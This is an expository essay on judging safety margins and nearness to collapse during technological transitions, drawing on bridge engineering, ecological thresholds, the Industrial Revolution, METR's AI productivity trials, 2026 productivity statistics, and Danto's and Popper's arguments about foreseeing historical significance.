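# Judging a society's safety margins during rapid technological change

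## Impact, safety margin and nearness to collapse

A technological transition is a period of a few generations or less in which new technology changes how a society produces, fights, communicates or governs. The Industrial Revolution is the standard example, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. People living through a transition usually want to know how large the effects will be, how much room remains before serious harm, and how close their society is to collapse. They often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them.

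Impact is the difference a technology makes to a society, compared with what would have happened without it. A threshold is the level of stress beyond which a system fails or shifts into a different state, and the safety margin is the distance between the present stress and that threshold. Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's political, economic or technical organisation. Judging impact requires comparing actual history with one that never took place, while judging a margin requires comparing two levels of stress at a single moment. Nearness to collapse depends on the margin, but also on which shocks arrive, how fast the stress is rising and whether a failure in one part spreads to others.

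A change with very large effects can leave a society with a wide or a narrow safety margin. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) discusses a worldwide move from fossil fuels to renewable energy. Oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets would disappear, oil towns would lose people, and cheap petrol would stop swaying elections. Yet people would still have food and power, and one large source of danger would shrink, so this huge impact would widen the margin. Small effects don't prove that a society is safe either. Steel and colleagues point out that a level of capacity that meets everyone's basic needs in good times may fall short in a drought. Until then, life in a society with a narrow margin can look much like life in one with a wide margin.

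The same difficulty arises with AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and institutions can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). They don't infer danger merely because capability is growing faster than control, since existing safeguards may still leave an adequate margin. They also note that a gap that has not changed for years may already be unsafe. Neither term has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet calculate the gap.

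### A bridge's margin and a society's

Engineers have the clearest notion of a margin, partly because they can load a part until it breaks. Their usual measure is the safety factor, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Safety Factors*, defines as the largest load that does not lead to a specified type of failure, divided by the load actually applied. A beam that carries 10 tonnes and could carry 30 has a safety factor of 3 and a margin of 20 tonnes. The type of failure has to be specified because a steel part may need one factor against bending permanently and another against fatigue, the damage that builds up under repeated loading. The ratio loses its meaning if the part is already failing at its working load, a point NASA missed with the space shuttle's seals.

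According to Hansson, engineers want the spare capacity to protect against heavier loads or worse materials than they foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the failure happens, failure mechanisms they may not know about, and human error. Only the loads and materials are matters of ordinary variation, while the other three are forms of ignorance.

How do engineers know the capacity of a bridge? They calculate it, and where calculation does not settle the matter they test. The Transportation Research Board, in *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019), describes two procedures. In a diagnostic test, engineers put a small fraction of the design load on the bridge, measure how it responds and use the measurements to correct their computer model, from which they then work out what the bridge could carry. In a proof load test they apply loads as large as the design code requires. If the bridge stands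 and suffers no permanent damage, it passes, and nobody has to extrapolate. Some bridges have failed in the most direct way: one in Serbia, one in Switzerland and one in France fell down during their tests. The results feed into a rating factor, which without its various allowances for uncertainty is

rating factor = (capacity − permanent load) / traffic load.

A bridge with a value of 1 can just carry the traffic that the rating assumes. Even after a successful test, engineers discount some of the measured strength. For instance, a seized bearing can stiffen a bridge on the day of the test, but engineers cannot rely on that stiffness later.

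None of this is possible for a society. Nobody can take one out of use, load it until something fails and then build another. There are also few comparable societies, whereas the US Federal Highway Administration (2022) counts more than 600,000 bridges under the states' load-rating programme. That many bridges can provide a base rate, which is how often an event occurs among comparable cases, before anyone considers particular evidence. They also provide experience. The structural engineer Theodore Galambos describes safety factors as the result of research and past successes and failures, and as the profession's judgment of what will be safe most of the time.

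The idea may still be useful where such experience is missing. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that in most applications uncertainty rules out an objective probability of failure, and that safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. A society can therefore leave a safety margin as engineers do, though it has no tested figure for the numerator of the ratio.

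### Distance to a threshold

Ecologists, who can rarely test a lake or a grassland to destruction, have a vocabulary that fits societies better. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, define resilience as a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. They picture the system as moving about inside a basin, pushed around by weather, prices and people's decisions. Over the rim lies another basin, in which the system works differently and from which it may not return. Resilience then has four components:

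- **Latitude** is the most a system can change before it loses its ability to recover. In the picture it is the width of the basin.
- **Resistance** is how hard the system is to change, or how steep the sides are.
- **Precariousness** is how close the system's present state is to the threshold.
- **Panarchy** is the influence of systems at larger and smaller scales, as when a market shift or an invasion sets off a local upheaval.

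Precariousness is the safety margin seen from the other end: the more precarious the system, the smaller its margin.

A small safety margin does not always mean an emergency. The human body works best at a temperature very close to the one that kills it, yet people seldom die from crossing that limit, because a hundred million years of warm-blooded evolution have produced strong controls on body temperature. Walker and colleagues warn against expecting similar protection in managed fisheries or farmland. These systems are recent, their controls have had little time to develop, and many of them have collapsed. A society undergoing rapid technological change probably resembles these systems more than it does the body, since much of what it depends on is new.

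Thresholds also move. As farmers spread fertiliser and manure over decades, phosphorus builds up in the soil around a lake, and the range of states from which the lake returns to clear water shrinks until it has almost gone. The lake can end up on course for turbid water and toxic algae because the threshold has moved, even if its own state has not. Likewise, a society's safety margin could shrink even if its load was steady and perfectly measured.

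Finding the threshold beforehand is harder still. Walker and Meyers (2004), in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, define a threshold as a breakpoint between two regimes of a system, and they built a database of published cases. Few of the studies had tested a hypothesis about a threshold in advance. More often, researchers reported the shift after it had happened. A crossing can also be hard to notice. In some rangelands, fire keeps shrubs down until they become so dense that too little grass remains to spread it. The shrubs then replace the grassland, but the landscape changes only gradually. The database leaves out thresholds in purely social systems.

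### What counts as a collapse

The most influential definition of collapse comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who wrote in 1988 that a society collapses when it undergoes "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The loss must happen within a few decades; Tainter counts anything slower as decline. Steel and colleagues explain that, in his usage, a society is more complex when it has more varied social roles and more unequal access to resources. A nation-state that breaks up into chiefdoms, for example, has lost a level of complexity.

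Steel and colleagues object that simplification can save a society. In the 7th century the Byzantine Empire sharply cut the size of its government, reorganised its economy around self-sufficient manors and survived. Tainter's definition, read literally, counts this as a collapse, although Tainter regarded it as an escape from one. Steel and colleagues propose instead that a system collapses when it loses so much collective capacity that its basic functions fail pervasively and in a way that is hard to reverse. For a society those functions include food, shelter and security, but a three-day power cut after a storm would not count as a collapse.

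Steel and colleagues define the loss needed for collapse in words, as a failure that affects a majority of the population. Sienicki and Sienicki state that they propose no universal numerical threshold. They leave it to whoever carries out each assessment to name the functions of concern, measure the loss and state what would count as restoration. Luke Kemp's recent definition, quoted in a Peace Magazine review of *Goliath's Curse*, refers to losses in hierarchy, population density and energy capture but gives no amounts.

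Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, disagree. They want quantitative thresholds for collapse, with the loss typically occurring within 25 years, about one human generation, and the consequences lasting longer than a generation. But they accept that the exact values will vary from case to case, and the events they list as so-called collapses differ widely. Detroit lost about 60% of its population in about 60 years. The Maya of lowland Guatemala declined by more than 90% in about a century. In the financial crash of 2008, imports and exports fell by more than 10% in over 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The declines of Detroit and the Maya were large enough to count as collapses but too slow to meet the 25-year rule.

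The Peace Magazine reviewer notes that rapid societal collapses are rare, so any base rate of collapse has to be estimated from few cases. The estimate also depends on the definition of collapse, because each definition includes a different set of cases.

A definition also has to specify which system is at risk. Since the 2004 hurricane season, private insurers in Florida have repeatedly gone bankrupt or left the state. American banks typically require home insurance before they issue a mortgage, and in 2018 real estate made up 22% of Florida's economy, while property taxes brought in about 30% of local government tax revenue. Steel and colleagues use the case to show how trouble in one system can threaten the systems connected to it. Whether the damage spreads depends on how people adapt, and some adaptations weaken the society further. So the insurance market may have a thin safety margin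 without Florida being close to collapse.

### Why speed matters

Planners need to know the safety margin in years, which depends partly on how fast people can react. The response lag is the time needed to notice a danger, decide on a remedy and put it into effect. The time margin is the time left before the threshold, minus the response lag. If the margin is negative, a response that begins today will take effect only after the threshold has been crossed.

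*Climate Tipping Points* (2019), by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, defines a similar measure, urgency, as the reaction time τ divided by the intervention time left, T. It defines an emergency as the product of probability, damage and urgency, E = p × D × τ / T. Urgency passes 1 exactly when the time margin reaches zero. The paper argues that the time left to prevent tipping "could already have shrunk towards zero", while the reaction time to reach net zero emissions is about 30 years (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019). Martin Siegert of Imperial College London called the work valuable and a little speculative, and added that perhaps it had to be. T is the least reliable number in the formula because it depends on where the thresholds lie.

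A system with a large safety factor can still leave too little time to respond. Suppose the load on a system is 12.5% of capacity, which gives a safety factor of 8. If the load doubles every 5 years, it reaches the threshold in 15 years. With a response lag of 20 years, the time margin is minus 5 years, so people should have started responding 5 years ago, when the load was 6.25% of capacity and the safety factor was 16. If the load instead grows by 2.5 percentage points a year, it reaches the threshold in 35 years, which leaves a time margin of 15 years.

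| Year | Load if it doubles every 5 years | Load if it rises 2.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 15 | 100% (threshold) | 50% |
| 35 | far beyond the threshold | 100% (threshold) |

The two loads are equal after 5 years, so an observer with readings from only years 0 and 5 cannot tell which path the society is on. The observer could tell from the year 10 reading, but by then a society on the doubling path would have only 5 years left, and the lag is 20 years.

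Now suppose the true capacity is twice what everyone estimated. On the doubling path, this adds 5 years, enough for one more doubling, and brings the time margin to exactly zero. On the steady path, it adds 40 years. The physicist Albert Bartlett illustrated the effect of doubling in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) with bacteria that double every minute. Their bottle is half full at 11:59 and full at noon. If they then find three more bottles, they fill those in two minutes.

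In general, with capacity C, present load L, doubling time d and yearly increase r, the time to the threshold is

- d × log₂(C / L) when the load grows exponentially, and
- (C − L) / r when it grows linearly.

In the exponential case, the time left before the load reaches the threshold is proportional to the doubling time but only to the logarithm of the safety factor C / L. Slowing the doubling from 5 years to 10 would move the threshold from 15 years away to 30, whereas doubling the capacity at the original pace would add only 5 years. Someone who knew the capacity only to within a factor of four could still place the date within a span of 10 years, provided the load kept doubling every 5 years. On the steady path, the same uncertainty could shift the date by a century or more.

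Both formulas assume that the threshold is constant. If the capacity in the linear case fell by one point a year, the 35 years would shrink to 25. Some systems also fail under rapid change at levels of stress they would survive if the change were slow. An observer inside a transition would therefore need to know the load, the threshold and how fast the gap between them is closing. Of these, the load is the most likely to have been recorded. Establishing the speed takes three readings even in this simple example, and judging by the evidence Walker and Meyers collected, thresholds are mostly discovered after they have been crossed.

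## What people saw of the Industrial Revolution and of later transitions

Historians usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (Riello and O'Brien, 2004), a working paper from the London School of Economics, surveys the diaries, novels and economic treatises of people who lived through it. It concludes that for several decades most of the population, most of the governing elite and many famous writers seemed unaware of any transition to a modern world. Those writers included Austen, Wordsworth, Byron and Burke, as well as the economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo. A widespread sense of irreversible change came only towards the middle of the 19th century.

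Politicians knew something about industry, but they followed overseas trade more closely because they had official figures for imports and exports. They had none for population until the first census, in 1801, and before then a significant minority of educated people thought Britain's population was stagnant or falling. In fact, it grew by about 40% between 1760 and 1801, according to figures in Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*. Once the censuses showed the growth, the authorities worried about how to pay for poor relief. Most of the elite hoped the Empire would absorb the extra people, and only a few writers on economics looked to machinery and steam.

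The term "industrial revolution" came from continental Europe. French, Belgian and German writers used it between 1799 and the 1840s, but it became popular in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884.

Some people did see a break with the past. Mokyr calls the claim that contemporaries were unaware of the Industrial Revolution "simply and patently false". In 1814 the Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". A year later the mill owner and reformer Robert Owen argued that the spread of manufacturing was giving the country's people a new character. In his essay *Signs of the Times* (1829), Thomas Carlyle called the period the Mechanical Age and complained that people had begun to treat education, religion and government as machinery too.

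The mathematician Charles Babbage spent years visiting workshops before he published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He ended the book by arguing that the more people discover, the more discoveries come within their reach. After nearly two years in Manchester, Friedrich Engels wrote in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) that the industrial revolution had been as important for England as the political revolution had been for France. He wrote in German, and no English translation appeared until the 1880s.

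A reader in 1835 could have found several good descriptions of the change, many of them gloomy. Robert Southey, the poet laureate, thought that the factory system produced physical and moral evil in proportion to the wealth it created. But nobody could establish whether the growth would last. Mokyr points out that in 1815 the progress of manufacturing might equally have been temporary or the start of a cumulative process.

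### Why the economists expected growth to stop

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had considered whether growth could last and concluded that it could not, for reasons the economic historian E. A. Wrigley sets out in an article for VoxEU. They reasoned that production requires land, labour and capital, and that labour and capital can increase indefinitely but the area of usable land cannot. Land supplied food and almost all raw materials, such as wool, leather and timber. Even metals depended on it, because smelting burned large amounts of wood and charcoal. To produce more, a country had to cultivate poorer land or farm its existing land more intensively, and eventually each extra worker or pound of capital would add less than the one before.

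Suppose the output of a fixed area of land is proportional to the square root of the labour and capital used on it. Quadrupling both then only doubles output, so output per worker halves. Malthus added that population tends to grow when wages rise, which pushes wages back down. Smith expected both wages and profits to be low in a country that had acquired all the riches its soil, climate and situation allowed. Ricardo thought this state would be permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

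The classical economists reasoned that an invention could raise the yield of an acre, but would only postpone the end of an economic expansion. They knew that England had advanced substantially over the previous two centuries. But Wrigley writes in a later book chapter, *The classical economists* (2016), that they saw no reason why most people should be better off at the end of an expansion than at its beginning.

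Wrigley thinks they were right about every economy they could have studied. He calls these economies organic, meaning that their energy came from plants. Photosynthesis captures less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them. That small share supplied firewood for heat, as well as food and fodder for the people and animals who did the mechanical work. Wind and water added little. If ironmasters had kept using charcoal, producing iron on the scale of the mid-19th century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland.

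Coal is also a product of photosynthesis, but it accumulated over geological time, so a country can burn more of it without taking land from crops. It first replaced wood in uses such as heating salt pans and dye vats, where a barrier kept the fuel away from the product. Ironmaking took many decades longer to switch because impurities in the coal spoiled the iron. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, so mechanical work was no longer limited by muscle power. By the 1850s coal supplied 92% of the energy used in England and Wales. This was about 75 times as much energy as firewood supplied in its highest decade in Wrigley's table, which starts in the 1560s.

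The theory failed because one of its premises had stopped being true, a change that began in England well before the economists wrote. Coal already provided 61% of the country's energy in the 1750s, two decades before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*, though still mainly as heat. Coal consumption per head had been doubling roughly every fifty years since Tudor times, so no sudden jump drew attention to the change. Wrigley leaves open whether the escape from dependence on land will last, because burning so much fossil fuel may undermine the gains.

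### How slowly incomes grew

Mokyr compares the growth estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made in the 1960s with later, lower ones by Nicholas Crafts. Most economic historians have moved towards the lower figures, though some still dispute them.

| Period | Income per head, Deane and Cole (% a year) | Income per head, Crafts (% a year) | Industrial output, Crafts (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
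| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | no figure |

At 0.17% a year, income per head rises by 7% in forty years. If farming made up a third of national income, a harvest one tenth below normal would cut income by about 3%, or roughly twenty years of growth at that rate. Nobody could have detected such a slow trend from ordinary experience, and there were no official statistics of national income.

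Even perfect statistics might have misled people at the time. On Crafts's figures, income per head grew more slowly in the first four decades of the Industrial Revolution than in the six decades before it. An observer in 1800 with these figures would have had good reason to think that the economy was nearing the limits of its growth. The growth rate remains uncertain even in hindsight. Deane and Cole's rates imply that income per head doubled from 1760 to 1830, while Crafts's imply a rise of about a quarter. Critics quoted by Mokyr say that the newer series largely reworks the same data.

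How could growth be so slow when factories were multiplying? Mokyr answers with a model of two sectors. If the modern sector produces a share s of total output, then

growth of the whole economy = s × growth of the modern sector + (1 − s) × growth of the traditional sector.

If the modern sector starts at 10% of output and grows by 4% a year while the traditional sector grows by 1%, the whole economy at first grows by 1.3% a year. Ten years later the rate is still only 1.39%, a change nobody would notice. The modern sector makes up 21% of the economy after thirty years and matches the traditional sector only after seventy-four. Mokyr thinks these hypothetical numbers fit the British record rather well.

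The change was hard to miss in the modern sector. Cotton output grew by 1.37% a year before 1760 and by 7.57% a year in the four decades after, fast enough to double in under ten years. Linen's growth rate rose only from 1.25% to 1.44%, so a cotton spinner and a linen weaver could have described their trades accurately and still disagreed about whether anything important was happening.

### Data, theory or place

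How much novelists and politicians saw of the Industrial Revolution depended a good deal on where they lived. The new industrial towns grew up mainly in the North, the Midlands and the Scottish Lowlands. Riello and O'Brien note that the South, East Anglia and most of Wales, Scotland and Ireland remained largely unscarred, and that Britain's rulers, bishops and literary elite mostly lived in the countryside and spent seasons in London and Bath. Jane Austen spent most of her life in the south of England. Elizabeth Gaskell moved to Manchester in 1832 and drew on the conditions she saw there in *Mary Barton* (1848). The towns became harder to ignore as they spread. England had 15 towns with more than 20,000 inhabitants in 1801 and 63 in 1851.

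Productivity growth may have been less concentrated in a few industries than this suggests. The economist Peter Temin, whom Mokyr cites, points out that Britain kept exporting linen, glass, beer, buttons, soap and candles successfully, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had become more productive.

Visiting the right town was not enough to understand the Industrial Revolution either. Riello and O'Brien also examined about 90 diaries and travel accounts by foreigners, many of whom toured mines, factories and ironworks. Alexis de Tocqueville described thirty or forty factories towering on the hills around Manchester, and the French writer Flora Tristan was terrified by a 500-horsepower steam engine. But the economist Michel Chevalier complained that such visitors admired the chimneys, bridges and forge fires without asking how England had come to have them. Factory owners also kept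 some visitors from looking closely because they feared industrial spies, and one Birmingham gun manufactory refused to admit the King of Saxony.

Census data corrected the mistake about population immediately, but better data would have helped the economists less. If Ricardo had seen Crafts's estimates in 1817, he would have found income per head growing by a fraction of a percent a year, much as one would expect in a country close to the limits of its land. Figures on energy would have been more useful to him, but only if he had already suspected that production depended on energy and that energy no longer had to come from the land.

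The economists, at least, were misled mainly by their theory. Mokyr reports Wrigley's view that they knew the technology of their day perfectly well and ruled out sustained growth largely by reasoning from first principles. Babbage looked at the same machines with a different idea of what limited production, and in 1832 he expected progress to continue, though he had no way to prove it then.

### The delay between adoption and productivity

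Economists faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s. American companies had bought many computers, yet labour productivity, or output per hour worked, was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch became known as the productivity paradox.

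The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation for the slow electrification of factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners had steam engines or waterwheels that still worked, in buildings designed around them. There, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine.

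The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a fault no longer stopped a whole floor. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, forty years after the first power stations. David found that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half the acceleration. He also noted that official figures miss part of the benefit when a technology brings new or better products.

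Computers eventually followed a similar path. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* dates a revival in American productivity growth to 1997–2005, starting about a decade after Solow's remark. But David's explanation is much easier to apply in hindsight. In 1987, weak productivity growth was to be expected whether computers were going to have a large but late impact or a small one. Many technologies never produce a productivity boom, and the history of the dynamo gives no way to identify them in advance.

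### METR's trials with software developers

Researchers have tried to measure AI's impact directly instead of waiting for national statistics. The best-known attempt comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on large, mature software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

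Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens, and they reported their own working times. Because developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

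Across 246 tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% saving, and those in machine learning 38%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to experienced people on demanding projects they knew well, and that later models might well speed up the same work.

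The size of the slowdown is less certain than the headline suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that "19% slower" and "24% more hours" are both defensible summaries. With a statistical method suited to so few developers, the plausible range runs from almost zero to about 42% longer. The developers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time lies far outside that range. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work than that AI slowed them down.

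METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though the uncertainty range for each estimate still included zero. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was likely larger.

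A transition can be hard to measure while living through it, because a trial estimates a technology's impact by comparing work done with it and work done without it. As people come to depend on the technology, that comparison becomes harder to arrange, and it becomes impossible first among the heaviest users.

METR has since turned to methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) gave a language model 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did with the programming agent Claude Code in January 2026. The model estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the resulting time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound, partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that takes an hour with AI but might not be worth two days' work without it.

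METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

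### The national figures and the companies' figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its estimates for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November. Productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

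The pickup mostly predates the recent advances in AI, and AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The annual figures don't follow the spread of AI either. Growth fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised numbers in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. Carollo and colleagues nonetheless expect large and lasting effects, and think most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

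The BLS also revises its estimates after publication. In the November release, it raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision is as large as the gap between the growth rates of the two business cycles, so a single quarter's estimate provides little information.

Mokyr's two-sector arithmetic can be applied to the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, against 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for very roughly 7% of output, and its growth adds about one percentage point to the national figure. Not all of the sector's growth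 can be due to AI, since its productivity had already been growing by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010.

The AI companies report far larger changes. Anthropic, which develops Claude, stated in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution or state how much of the code is used without human changes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI.

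These figures are good evidence that the way programmers work has changed almost completely at a few companies. They are much weaker evidence about how much more the companies achieve. Kwa (2026), a METR note whose conclusions others at METR dispute, tries to get from one to the other. It starts from an earlier Anthropic figure, 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest model

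increase in research output = (increase in code)^β.

With β at one half, 8 times the code means about 2.8 times the research output per person. This falls to about 2 times after allowing for the chance that AI writes longer code for the same job. Kwa's own central guess is 2.5 times. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which extra code does not supply. On one estimate of how much computing power matters, a 2.8-fold increase in output per researcher speeds up research and development as a whole by only about 1.8 times.

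The calculation works unusually well for a factor of 8, because the result stays between about 2.7 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can stand in for other research work. For a factor of 45, the same equations and assumptions give anything from about 4 to about 12, so the code figures have become less informative about research output as they have grown.

Revenue is harder to inflate with unnecessary work, because it comes from paying customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 86 times its level at the end of 2024, while its headcount had grown a little over fivefold, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Revenue per employee was therefore about 15 times as high, but this increase mostly reflects how much people want the product. National accounts would also subtract the computing the company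 buys from others before counting what its staff produced.

Software development shows signs of the bottleneck that David described in electrified factories, where the new motor was in place before the rest of the building had changed. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the step that holds up work at Anthropic. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the software company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains did.

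## Can anyone tell at the time which events will matter?

British economists misread the Industrial Revolution partly because they lacked figures, but mostly because they had the wrong theory. Later economists could correct both problems. The 20th-century philosophers Arthur Danto and Karl Popper argued that people living through events also face a kind of ignorance that no data or theory can remove, because it concerns things that haven't happened yet.

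### Danto's ideal chronicler

In an article of 1962, Danto imagined an observer who "knows whatever happens the moment it happens, even in other minds" and writes it all down at once. He called this observer the ideal chronicler and asked whether the record would give historians everything they want. He concluded that it would not, because historians constantly describe events by referring to later ones. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true of 1618, but the chronicler could not have written it that year. The entry for Isaac Newton's birth would record just another baby. Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

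1. An event's significance depends on its relations to later events.
2. The ideal chronicler knows everything up to the present and nothing after it.
3. So the chronicler cannot state an event's significance when it happens.

The premise about significance is too strong if it covers every kind of significance, because an earthquake that kills 50,000 people matters on the day, whatever follows. But the premise fits what historians usually want to know, which is what an event led to. Danto noted that the chronicler could not even write that one event "is a cause of" another, because the effect would not have happened yet.

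Some philosophers conclude from this that the past changes as new truths about it accumulate. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto's thought experiment involves confusing an event's properties with its relations to other events. *Fixity of the Past* (2023) makes the same objection using the Earth and the Moon. They are 384,400 km apart, but it would be nonsense to say that the Earth acquires this distance where the Moon is. Likewise, nothing happened to 1618 when the war ended. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help anyone living in 1618, because a relation between two events can't hold until both exist.

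Danto stipulated that his chronicler knows nothing of the future, but real people can guess. An ambassador in Prague in 1618 could not have been certain that the war would last thirty years, but he might have had good reasons to expect a long one. Danto's argument rules out certainty but leaves open how often such guesses are right. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) attributes a stronger claim to Danto, that even an observer with unlimited powers of analysis could not anticipate the verdict of future historians. It also lists events that people immediately called historic and still do, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall.

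According to *What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, complete information about the present can fail to reveal an event's significance for two reasons. Sometimes the outcome isn't settled. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun, since that depends on many later generations. At other times the facts are available, but observers lack the concept they need to interpret them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and overlooked the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later thought the valley showed the effects of ice as plainly as a burnt-down house shows the effects of fire.

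The problem of unsettled outcomes mostly doesn't apply to safety margins. The stress on a system and the stress it can bear are facts about the present, so "this bridge can carry 30 tonnes" does not refer to any later event. Darwin's kind of mistake is more worrying. People could see evidence that a margin is narrow without knowing what it is evidence of, much as Britain's economists lived among coal mines without thinking of energy as what limited production. *What did Danto show?* concludes that Danto's argument has negligible practical importance, because everyone already knows that some explanations must wait and that new concepts may replace old ones. That conclusion is reasonable for historians, who can usually wait for those explanations and concepts.

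### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to forecast the course of history from its laws, patterns or trends. He had Karl Marx particularly in mind. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had refuted such theories on strictly logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, of which three do most of the work:

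1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper then concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history. McDonough mentions antibiotics, and Malthus, who could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population. The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is easier to dispute. Popper thought it convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood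 what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that Popper has made his claim true by definition. He counts only what nobody knows yet as future knowledge, which excludes anything successfully predicted. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep influencing history, but it bases this on past experience, whereas Popper had promised a proof.

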